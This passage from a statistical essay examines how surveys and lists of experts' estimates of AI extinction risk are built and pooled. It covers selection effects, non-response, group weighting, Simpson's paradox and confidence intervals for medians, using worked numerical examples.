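| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
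| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 29 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Sceptics in the collaboration, 2023 | 11 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | – |
| Concerned group in the collaboration, 2023 | 11 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | – |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 34.1% |
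| Harvard audience before the event, 2026 | 89 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline, development unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Panel experts, slow AI progress, 2026 | – | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | – |
| Panel experts, rapid AI progress, 2026 | – | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | – |

Superforecasters sometimes give higher estimates than experts or the public. In the same round of the panel, their median probability that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters therefore do not generally think that little can go wrong with AI, but in the tournament they disagreed with the experts about whether the harm would extend to everyone on Earth.

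### Selection by prior concern

The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, which was also the median among AI researchers on AI Impacts' broad question in 2023. Roughly half of those researchers therefore gave an answer no higher than the lowest at the summit. The summit's question covered only the period up to 2100, which should, if anything, have made the answers there lower.

People choose their work partly by what they think matters. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million has little reason to spend a career on preventing it, unlike someone who puts it at 30%. A survey of people who work on the problem therefore misses most of the low estimates. The summit's organisers acknowledge that their respondents have probably already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated attention.

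Invitations may narrow the range further. One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people from a single intellectual circle, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event had such a focus but disputed the critic's suggestion that the reading list had steered the answers. Even if every attendee had answered more carefully worded questions, the median would still describe only people who had entered the field and received an invitation.

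Selection can also lower a group's estimate. People who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, so a survey of AI developers can miss them. The Harvard survey lists career selection as one reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. Surveys of safety researchers have the opposite problem, because they miss people who were not worried enough to join the field.

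### People who do not reply

AI Impacts avoids most of this problem by writing to everyone it can reach who has published in certain AI venues, whatever they think about risk. Most of them do not reply. The response rate was 15% in 2023, and Portfolio's figures for the 2024 survey imply a rate of about 8%, or nearer 10% if many of the addresses no longer worked. Company staff are also probably underrepresented among the people invited.

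A low response rate does not by itself distort a mean. If r is the response rate, then

error in the mean = (1 − r) × (mean of those who replied − mean of those who did not)

Non-response causes no error in the mean if respondents and non-respondents have the same average estimate, but when only 8% respond, almost all of any difference between the two averages becomes error. The respondents' mean on the broad question in 2024 was 18.3%. If the other 92% of researchers would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone would be 0.08 × 18.3 + 0.92 × 10, or 10.7%. With a response rate of 15% and the same two averages, it would be 11.2%, so nearly doubling the number of replies would have reduced the error only slightly.

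AI Impacts thinks that worried people probably reply more often, but not often enough to change the results much. Its 2023 survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid respondents and sent many reminders, to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. Only about 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, and human extinction did not come up until the third page. So most of the researchers who did not take part had not seen a question about extinction, though some may have recognised the organisers' names or remembered an earlier survey.

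AI Impacts also estimated how many respondents could belong to the AI safety community. It reasoned that such people would say they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% of respondents said so. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of advanced AI a probability of at least 5%. Even if that 58% included everyone in the 10.3%, leaving them out would reduce the share to (58 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3), or 53%. That is still more than half, so the median would remain at 5%.

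This is a good argument against the claim that a few committed activists produced the result, but a weaker one against the possibility that mildly worried people were slightly more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI. If people whose answer is 5% or higher reply k times as often as everyone else, the odds of such an answer are k times as high in the sample as in the population. In the sample, 58% gave such an answer, so the odds were 1.38. If k is above 1.38, fewer than half of all researchers would give such an answer, and the true median would be below 5%.

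Differences of that size do occur. AI Impacts found that women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84% of it. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall figure. Nobody can measure non-respondents' opinions in the same way, and k could be below 1 or well above it.

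AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject. They had little reason to take part out of concern, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. But because many people answer exactly 5%, two groups can share that median and have quite different means. The evidence supports the claim that the median researcher sees a risk of around 5%, but it cannot show that the mean or the share of very high answers is accurate.

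These checks all concern 2023. In 2024 fewer researchers replied, and the share giving a probability of 10% or more rose from 46.5% to 51%. Even with no change in opinion, the whole rise could have occurred if this group had become only 20% more likely to reply relative to other researchers. That could easily happen after a year in which AI risk was often in the news.

### People who belong to two groups

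A superforecaster who works on existential risk fits two of the tournament's groups, superforecasters and experts, so someone has to decide which group to count them in. About ten superforecasters (11%) said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. Among the experts the figure was 44%, so more than half of the experts had done less of this work than those superforecasters.

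Suppose the analysts had moved all ten to the general experts on existential risk, increasing that group from 15 people to 25. If the newcomers had all given lower estimates than the original members, the group's median would have fallen from the eighth-lowest of the original answers to the third-lowest. The median of the remaining superforecasters would have moved by at most five places in a ranking of nearly ninety. Reassigning a few borderline people can therefore change a small group's median much more than a large group's.

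A group's label can also be wrong. One anonymous participant said afterwards that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster, though they were not one, and another had the impression that selection for the group had not been very strict. These are only two recollections, but they affect how much weight the 0.38% estimate deserves, since it is often quoted as the view of proven forecasters.

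The same thing can happen in the imaginary field. Suppose ten of the 40 danger specialists who replied also build AI systems, and a new analyst counts them as builders. The builders' mean rises from 1% to (60 × 1% + 10 × 10%) / 70, or 2.3%. The mean of all 100 replies is still 4.6%, because the same people gave the same answers. A newspaper that reported only the group results could still say that concern among builders had more than doubled.

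### Whether specialists know more

Specialists in a danger usually give higher estimates of it than other people do. In the tournament, the nuclear experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. The ratio, about 7, is close to the one for AI. This might be because specialists have learnt things that others do not know, or because they were already worried when they chose to specialise.

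In the imaginary field, everybody may have started at 1%, with the 100 danger specialists raising their estimates to 10% after years of study. Or those 100 people may always have believed 10% and taken jobs studying the danger for that reason. A survey taken today would return the same answers in both cases, so it is hard to tell which happened. But if builders studied the subject for a few years, they would also arrive at 10% in the first case and stay at 1% in the second.

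Field's work is the most direct attempt to connect knowledge with concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. He did not ask for a probability. Respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match the detailed results.)

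People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

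That is possible, but the correlation of −0.23 is weak evidence for it. It accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Roughly 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also took part in. They knew the terms from their work and were much less inclined than the other respondents to call the risks overstated. This group could produce much of the correlation even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else. Field also warns that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

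His survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect the ratings to change more, though people learn less from a text that takes under five minutes to read than from real study.

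The adversarial collaboration tested much longer exposure to the arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking to people who were worried about AI, and by the end both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, which suggests that their low estimates were not simply due to unfamiliarity with the case for concern. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. However, the organisers had picked the sceptics for their strong views, and people with milder views might have moved further.

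The Harvard audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the idea that exposure to the arguments makes newcomers more concerned, but these newcomers had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and had just heard a persuasive speaker argue one side, even if the moderator raised objections. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as people who did not. If knowledge alone raised concern, the well-informed should have started higher, unless newcomers came only if they were already worried.

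Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk in the tournament overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, and that their own forecasts were extreme only over the long range. These findings count against taking the specialists' estimates at face value. Karger and colleagues interpret them as a sign that people looked for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback was less likely. Social circles may be part of the explanation, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone whose colleagues mostly say 20% can easily misjudge what other people believe, but it does not follow that their own estimate of the risk is wrong.

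The selection argument has a similar limit, because high estimates can result from selection and still be correct. If worried people were right to worry, those who saw the danger early would have entered the field first. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so those results don't favour either group.

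A better test would record people's estimates before they chose a speciality and again some years later, then compare those who became specialists with colleagues who went into other work. If the future specialists started out no more worried than their colleagues, that would favour the first history, and if they already gave estimates of 10% as students, that would favour the second. Both effects probably operate, but none of these surveys can measure how much each contributes. Until one does, it seems reasonable to treat the specialists' higher median as some evidence of greater risk, but weaker evidence than the same median from people who had not chosen the subject for themselves.

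## How unequal group sizes move a pooled figure

When organisers publish one figure for specialists and everybody else together, simple arithmetic gives each group's influence on it. The weights of all the groups sum to one, and under headcount weighting group g has the weight

w_g = n_g / N

where n_g is the number of respondents in the group and N is the number in all groups together. If μ_g is the group's mean answer, then

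pooled mean = Σ w_g × μ_g

The sign Σ means that the products for all the groups are added together. The result equals the sum of all N answers divided by N, because n_g × μ_g is the sum of the answers in group g.

The median has no such shortcut, and the group medians and group sizes together are not enough to find it. The calculation also needs F_g(m), the share of group g answering m or less. The pooled median is the value m that solves

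Σ w_g × F_g(m) = 1/2

With a finite number of answers, the left side rises in steps. If it jumps past one half at an answer, that answer is the median. If it stays at exactly one half between two neighbouring answers, the median is by convention their midpoint.

The pooled median always lies between the lowest and highest group medians. At most half of each group's answers fall below the lowest group median, so at most half of the pooled weight does too. At least half of each group's answers are at or below the highest group median, so at least half of the pooled weight is too. Changing the weights can move the pooled median anywhere within that range. Likewise, the pooled mean can move anywhere between the lowest and highest group means, but not outside them.

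The speed of the movement differs, however. If a small share of weight, Δ, passes from group A to group B, then

change in pooled mean = Δ × (μ_B − μ_A)

change in pooled median ≈ Δ × (F_A(m) − F_B(m)) / f(m)

where f(m) is the density of answers around the median, meaning the share of all respondents per percentage point. The mean changes at a constant rate. The median changes quickly where f(m) is small, that is, where few people answer. If all the respondents stood in a line ordered by their answers, a change of weights would move the middle of the line past a certain number of people. Where many people gave the same answer, the median would stay the same. Where people are sparse, it would have to travel a long way to pass the same number. When two groups disagree strongly, the sparse stretch usually lies between them, and the pooled median falls there when the groups are about equal in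 size.

### Two groups of five

In an invented example, the five people in group A put p(doom) at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the five in group B put it at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Group A has a median of 0.5% and a mean of 0.76%, and group B has a median of 20% and a mean of 25%.

We can enlarge a group without changing its opinions by copying every answer. Three copies of group A make 15 people with the same mean, median and percentiles as the original five. With 15 people from A and five from B, the ordered list begins with three answers each of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%. The tenth and eleventh of the 20 answers are both 1%, so the median is 1%. The mean is 0.75 × 0.76% + 0.25 × 25%, or 6.8%.

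| People in A | People in B | Two middle answers | Pooled median | Pooled mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 1% and 1% | 1% | 6.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 2% and 5% | 3.5% | 12.9% | 40% |
| 5 | 15 | 10% and 10% | 10% | 18.9% | 60% |

From the first row to the last, the median increases tenfold and the mean nearly triples. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but a change in the relative size of two blocs can move it a lot.

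The group medians alone do not determine the pooled median. If all five people in A had said 0.5% and all five in B had said 20%, the group medians would be unchanged, but the pooled median of the equal groups would be 10.25% instead of 3.5%.

The median moves in steps as group B's share of the respondents grows:

| Group B's share of respondents | Pooled median |
|---|---|
| Below 16.7% | 0.5% |
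| 16.7% to 37.5% | 1% |
| 37.5% to 50% | 2% |
| 50% to 62.5% | 5% |
| 62.5% to 83.3% | 10% |
| Above 83.3% | 20% |

When the two groups are the same size, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, which in the example are 2% and 5%. Adding an eleventh person to the two groups of five would lower the median to 2% if they answered like group A, or raise it to 5% if they answered like group B. One extra person would have the same effect on two groups of 500, whereas the mean would barely change. An average taken on the log-odds scale also depends on the mix of respondents, but gives different figures.

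Real groups overlap more than A and B do, so their pooled median rarely has to cross a range that contains no answers. A small group can still noticeably move the pooled figure if its opinions are far from everyone else's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a mean of 50.5% for the 89 people in the Harvard audience, compared with 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' broad question in 2023. If the two groups were pooled by headcount, the audience would have a weight of only 6.3% but would raise the mean from 16.2% to 18.4%. That increase is slightly more than the whole rise among researchers between 2023 and 2024. If all 89 had answered 10% or more, about 50.4% of the pool would have done so, just enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

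### A trend without a change of mind

The three mixes of A and B could also be three yearly surveys. In the first year 15 people from A and five from B reply, in the second five from each, and in the third five from A and 15 from B. Group A's median is 0.5% in all three years and group B's is 20%, but the pooled median rises from 1% to 3.5% to 10% because the mix of respondents changes. The mean and the share of estimates at 10% or more also rise, so a newspaper could wrongly report that fear of an AI catastrophe has risen tenfold in two years.

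A pooled figure can rise while everybody becomes less worried. Suppose that by the third year every person has halved their estimate, so that group A's mean is 0.38% and group B's is 12.5%. With five people from A and 15 from B, the pooled mean is 9.5%, up from 6.8% in the first year, and the pooled median is 5%, up from 1%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

If the organisers recorded which group each respondent belonged to, they can split a change in the mean into a part due to changed opinions and a part due to changed composition:

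change in pooled mean = Σ (average w_g) × (change in μ_g) + Σ (average μ_g) × (change in w_g)

Each average is taken over the two surveys being compared. The first sum is the part due to opinions, and it is zero if no group's mean has changed. The second is the part due to composition, and it is zero if the weights have stayed the same. In the case where everyone halved their estimate, both groups have an average weight of one half, so the first sum is

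0.5 × (0.38 − 0.76) + 0.5 × (12.5 − 25) = −6.4

The average means are 0.57% for A and 18.75% for B, so the second sum is

0.57 × (−0.5) + 18.75 × 0.5 = +9.1

Together they give the observed rise of about 2.7 points. In the original version, where nobody changed their mind, the first sum is zero and composition accounts for the entire rise of 12.1 points.

The split between changes in opinion and changes in composition depends partly on which year's weights are used. The effect of the halved estimates would be −3.4 points with the first year's weights and −9.5 with the third year's, because the people who lowered their answers most had become a larger part of the sample. Averaging the weights gives a figure between the two. All three methods show that opinion fell and composition pushed the mean up, which is usually what a reader most needs to know.

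Analysts can also hold the composition fixed for a median, although a median does not split into a sum in this way. They reweight the third year's answers so that each group has its first-year share, then recalculate the median. In the example, the result is 0.5%, half the first year's 1%, so the fall in estimates is visible again. For this method to work, every survey must define the groups in the same way.

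### Composition in surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, AI Impacts extended its survey from authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to authors in six venues, which changed the mix of respondents. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. This is the right group to check because it is drawn from the same conferences as the earlier respondents, but they seem to have checked it for only some of the questions.

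Mean estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment changed little between 2022 and 2023, although many more people responded. On the broad wording, the mean was 15.7% among 149 respondents in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023 among 1,321, about nine times as many. On the wording about loss of control, it was 20.5% among 162 and 19.4% among 661. Neither median changed. Changes in group size shift a pooled figure only if the groups differ in opinion and their relative sizes change.

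The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the same two surveys. If the new mix of venues had caused this, one would expect a similar fall on the broad wording, but that mean rose by half a point. The sample of 149 is small, but the standard error of its mean (how far a sample mean typically lies from the population mean) is only about 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a five-point fall. The cause of the drop remains unclear, but the change in venues looks like a poor explanation.

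There is less evidence for 2024, but Grace and colleagues found some differences within the 2023 sample that could matter if the mix of respondents had changed a year later. On the extinction questions, researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and 5% for those from Europe. People who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. People in academia and industry both had a median of 5%, so a modest shift between those two groups would probably not move the overall median much.

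A change in respondents' regions probably did not by itself double the median on the broad wording to 10%, because the change would have to be very large for one year. Suppose that 55% of the researchers educated in Asia and 43% of the others answered 10% or more. If a third of the sample were educated in Asia, 47% of all respondents would be at 10% or more, as in 2023. To raise this to 50%, and so bring the median to 10%, the Asian share would have to grow from a third to 58%. If the two percentages were 60% and 40%, the Asian share would have to grow from 35% to 50%. Several smaller shifts in the same direction might have contributed to the increase.

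Surveys can also differ in whom the analysts exclude. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied to the 2024 survey, but that only 1,580 remained after the researchers excluded those invited by mistake. They removed almost a quarter of the replies before calculating a median. Excluding people outside the target population is correct, but if an earlier survey kept such people, their removal in 2024 could explain part of the difference between the years.

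The surest way to rule out a change in the mix of respondents is to ask the same people twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, did this for forecasts of when machines will match or surpass human workers, though not for forecasts of risk. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' first survey in 2016, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to an earlier answer. The date by which these 49 people, taken together, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey.

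A new sample of authors from the same two conferences gave a date of 2060, almost the same as the 2058 given by the full 2016 sample. Both results could be true if people who had entered the field since 2016 expected such machines earlier than their older colleagues. But the later date among the 49 is not statistically significant, and the new sample was given a slightly easier definition, which covered more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task.

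Returning respondents can also differ from those who drop out. Zhang and colleagues found that 14% of the people who answered again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not answer again, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect earlier dates. This difference cannot have created the shift from 2062 to 2076, because the same 49 people answered both times, but it makes the shift a less reliable guide to how opinion changed in the field as a whole.

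### Sampling error is a separate problem

Pooled figures also vary because each survey reaches a different set of people by chance. Penn State's *For A Median* explains how to calculate a confidence interval for a median from the ordered answers alone. Each person drawn at random from a population has an even chance of being below its median, so the number of respondents below it follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

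With 21 respondents, the sample median is the eleventh-lowest answer, and the sixth and sixteenth give a useful interval around it. The sixth answer is above the population median only if five or fewer respondents fall below that median. This is as likely as getting five or fewer heads in 21 coin tosses, which has a probability of about 1.3%. The sixteenth answer is equally likely to be too low, so the interval from the sixth to the sixteenth contains the population median with a probability of about 97%.

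The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it suits skewed answers such as these. It also shows how little we can learn from a very small group. With five respondents, even the interval from the lowest to the highest answer has a confidence level of only 94%. If the five people in group B were a random sample from a larger population, that population's median could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 60%.

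In larger samples, a 95% interval for the median extends roughly √n places on either side of the middle answer. For the 1,321 researchers who answered the broad question in 2023, that is about 36 places each way, from the 625th answer to the 697th. The lower end is 5%. The upper end is very near the first answers of 10%, which begin at around the 700th place because 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. Even a survey of this size can therefore leave some doubt about whether the median is 5% or close to 10%.

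*Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles* explains that the same reasoning works for any other percentile, with the fraction of the population below that percentile in place of one half. The tail is harder to estimate than the middle. With 21 respondents, there is an 11% chance (0.9 to the power of 21) that all of them fall below the population's 90th percentile and the survey misses the most worried tenth.

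More respondents reduce all of these errors but don't correct a wrong mix of groups. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people like A and people like B, with a median of 3.5% and a mean of 12.9%. If people like A reply three times as often, three quarters of the answers will come from them however long the survey runs.

| Respondents | Pooled median | 95% interval for the median | Pooled mean | Standard error of the mean |
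|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.2% to 2% | 6.8% | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 1% | 0.5% to 1% | 6.8% | 1.0 point |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1% to 1% | 6.8% | 0.3 points |

The mean is 6.1 points too low in every row. This error is about twice the standard error with 20 respondents, which a careful reader might at least allow for, but almost 19 times the standard error with 2,000. At that size, the interval for the median also shrinks to a single incorrect value. The larger survey gives a more precise estimate of what people like A and B would say in a three-to-one mix, but the real population doesn't have that mix. Weighting the answers differently could correct this, but only if the analysts know the true shares.

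A narrow interval also does not mean that respondents agree with one another. In Grace and colleagues' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, the interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They attribute this to the larger sample, which made them more certain of the average view, and not to researchers' predictions moving closer together.

### When headcount weighting is right

Let π_g be the share of group g in the target population. If each group's respondents are typical of the group, the error that headcount weighting introduces into the mean is

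error from the mix = Σ (w_g − π_g) × μ_g

With two groups, this becomes (w_B − π_B) × (μ_B − μ_A). For the imaginary field of AI researchers, that is (0.4 − 0.1) × (10 − 1), or 2.7 percentage points, the difference between the respondents' mean of 4.6% and the field's mean of 1.9%.

The error disappears if the groups have the same mean or if their shares of the sample match their shares of the population. Weighting by headcount therefore describes a population correctly when everyone in it answers, or when the survey samples people at random and all groups are equally likely to reply. If a tenth of the builders and a tenth of the danger specialists had answered, the sample would have contained 90 builders and 10 specialists, and the plain average of their replies would have been 1.9%.

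AI Impacts designed its 2023 survey so that venues with more authors received more invitations, which is appropriate if the target population is authors in those venues. It collected about 21,800 authors' names, found email addresses for 92% of them and wrote to every address. The previous survey wrote to a random half of the authors at its two conferences, which also preserves the proportions. Giving each venue the same weight would have made the result less representative of that population, because an author at a small venue would have counted for more than one at a large venue. The design could not guarantee that all kinds of authors would reply equally often.

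Organisers sometimes decide how many people to recruit from each group, as they did for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's ratio of superforecasters to experts does not match that of any wider population. An average that counts every participant equally therefore describes the participants but not informed opinion in general, and there is no reason to expect a second tournament with different group sizes to reproduce it.

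Even a correct headcount figure can mislead people who compare it across years, because the population can change. Suppose the imaginary field grows from 100 danger specialists to 300 while the number of builders stays at 900. If nobody changes their mind, the field's mean still rises from 1.9% to 3.25%, and a perfect survey would report that rise. But it would be false to say that researchers had become more worried, since the whole increase came from hiring.

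## How published pooled figures and lists are built

The formulas for group weights treat each respondent as one entry, but people who combine estimates from many sources first have to decide whether an entry is a survey, a named person, a published estimate or a language model. This choice often affects the result more than the formula does.

### A market on the average of surveys

Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* is a question on a prediction site where people bet with play money. Its creator promised to settle it with the mean of all surveys from 2025, weighted by sample size, which is headcount weighting. A survey qualifies if it asks specifically about extinction caused by AI and has no major methodological problems, which users decide by discussion or a vote in the comments. The rule sets no deadline for the extinction, so the average could combine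 surveys with different time limits.

In January 2026 the market's creator reported their own survey of 21 respondents from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The mean was 18.7% and the median was 10%. If nobody pointed out another survey within a few weeks, this one would settle the market, with its 21 respondents representing all AI researchers. If their answers varied as much as those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the standard error of the mean would be about 5 percentage points, so even a perfectly random sample would be compatible with a true mean anywhere from 9% to 29%.

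A large survey would have made the small one almost irrelevant. Suppose AI Impacts had asked its broad question in 2025 and received the same 1,321 answers as in 2023, with their mean of 16.2%. The result would have been

(21 × 18.7 + 1,321 × 16.2) / 1,342 = 16.2%

The conference survey would have had a weight of 1.6%. The result could have ranged from 15.9%, if all 21 people had answered zero, to 17.5%, if they had all answered 100%. Weighting the two surveys equally would have given 17.45%.

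However, the large survey might not have qualified, because the rule requires a question about extinction and AI Impacts asks about extinction or permanent disempowerment. If the rule were read strictly, the 21 people would have had all the weight instead of 1.6%, so the vote on which surveys to admit matters far more here than the weighting formula.

The market's creator did not say at first whether the surveys' means or medians would count. After seeing the results, the creator chose means, because a weighted mean of medians would be "kind of weird". With medians, the two surveys above would have combined to 5.1%. The choice also makes the market's description misleading, because it gives the current figure as "around 5–10%", which, as a commenter pointed out, came from medians in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Comparing that range with a mean of 18.7% wrongly suggests a steep rise, since the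 2022 means were 15.7% on the broad wording and 20.5% on the wording about loss of control.

In early 2026 the market page displayed a "19% chance", which was the traders' forecast of a survey average. Someone who saw only the number and the title could easily mistake it for the traders' own estimate of the risk.

### Lists of names

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that many people use to compare estimates. In late 2024 the list had 23 entries. Nineteen were individuals, such as Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. The other four were groups: the tournament's superforecasters, the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023, 44 AI safety researchers surveyed in 2021, and AI engineers from a survey whose methodology PauseAI says may be flawed.

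A reader who scans PauseAI's list is roughly averaging the entries, with equal weight for each row, although PauseAI does not average them itself. Musk therefore counts for as much as all 1,321 researchers who answered the broad question. The 19 individuals fill 83% of the rows. If every person counted equally, those 19 would have a combined weight of 1.3% and the 1,321 researchers would have 90%. These two weights leave out the engineers, whose number the list does not give.

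The layout of PauseAI's list affects how much weight some estimates get. The tournament's domain experts have no row of their own, and their 3% appears in a note under the superforecasters. Researchers with their own rows may also have answered the 2023 survey and so be counted twice. The tournament figures are medians, but the figure for machine-learning researchers is a mean, which ranged from 14.4% to 19.4% depending on the question's wording. PauseAI warns that definitions differ and that people often leave out the time horizon.

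Ranges make individual estimates harder to average. By November 2026, at least 39 well-known people had publicly stated a p(doom), and 14 of them had given a range. The table shows the average of all 39 using the bottom, middle or top of each range. It treats "more than 80%" as 80% and "more than zero" as zero, and uses Hinton's all-things-considered 10–20%.

| Value taken from each range | Mean of 39 people | Median |
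|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 29.6% | 10% |
| Midpoint | 34.5% | 20% |
| Upper end | 39.4% | 25% |

The median more than doubles from the first row to the last. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the risk is above zero. Dropping them would raise the mean at the midpoint by almost two points.

A midpoint can also misstate what someone meant. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. The midpoint is 50%, but he did not give that as his estimate. He had written that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident either way, in a scenario where very powerful AI arrives soon.

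Other figures have lost a condition or a date when they were added to lists. Geoffrey Irving's 50% is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, put a 50% probability on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on extinction, so his entry depends on which outcome the compiler means. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his 5–50% in 2011. No formula for combining the entries can fix this, and the compiler would have to go back and ask each person the same question.

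Such lists consist of well-known people who have publicly stated a probability, so they are not a representative sample of any group. A researcher who finds the question pointless will probably not state one, and so will be left out.

The list in Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* avoids some of these problems. It accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, and sorts people by their reasons, from those who think external control of AI will suffice to those who think alignment is unsolvable. It keeps ranges intact, flags people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI, and gives no pooled figure. It is probably more useful than an average of the same people's estimates for a reader who wants to know why estimates differ.

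### A database of existential risk estimates

The most careful collection began as a literature review. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compiled the review between 2017 and 2020 to evaluate the methods behind published estimates, according to *Key concepts*, a guide from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They set out the method and evidence for each estimate. Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, put their material into a public spreadsheet along with estimates from elsewhere. Aird called it a "living document" and invited anyone to suggest additions.

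Each row in the database is one published estimate of one risk, so a whole survey gets one row, as does one person's remark in an interview. In 2020, the estimates for AI ranged from 0.05%, by James Fodor, to 50%, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Fodor's estimate covers only one route to catastrophe, and he gave it mainly to show how far he disagreed with the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate of 10% is also in the database. Christiano's entry is about 10%, a figure he said he made up and called "kind of a random number", but it measures how much the risk reduces the expected value of the future.

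Aird (2020) warns that the estimates are probably not very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. He adds that most entries within a category do not measure exactly the same thing, and that he may have misread some of them. CSER advises against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact. The slides *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates* list similar mistakes, including mixing different time horizons and giving weak sources the same weight as strong ones.

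One copy of the spreadsheet nevertheless has averages for the total risk from all causes, along with columns that convert each estimate to a common period of a century. For an estimate p over T years, the conversion is

risk over a century = 1 − (1 − p)^(100/T)

The philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century, and the 50% that the astronomer Martin Rees gave for the end of civilisation by 2100 becomes 51.1%. The conversion assumes a constant annual risk, which few of the estimators would accept, and it requires a number of years. Four of the 12 estimates of total risk have no number in the relevant column and drop out. One of these, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives its period as "in the next century", so it could have stayed in.

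The eight remaining estimates have a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. The spreadsheet also has a column of subjective quality weights, which gives 10 to a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, 3 to the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 to each of the other six. The printed averages ignore these weights. Other defensible choices produce different figures:

| Treatment of the estimates | Mean | Median |
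|---|---|---|
| As printed, equal weights | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| With the spreadsheet's quality weights | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| With the 80,000 Hours estimate, at 3% | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| With Metaculus' mean (8%) instead of its median (1%) | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Without Rees | 13.5% | 17.0% |

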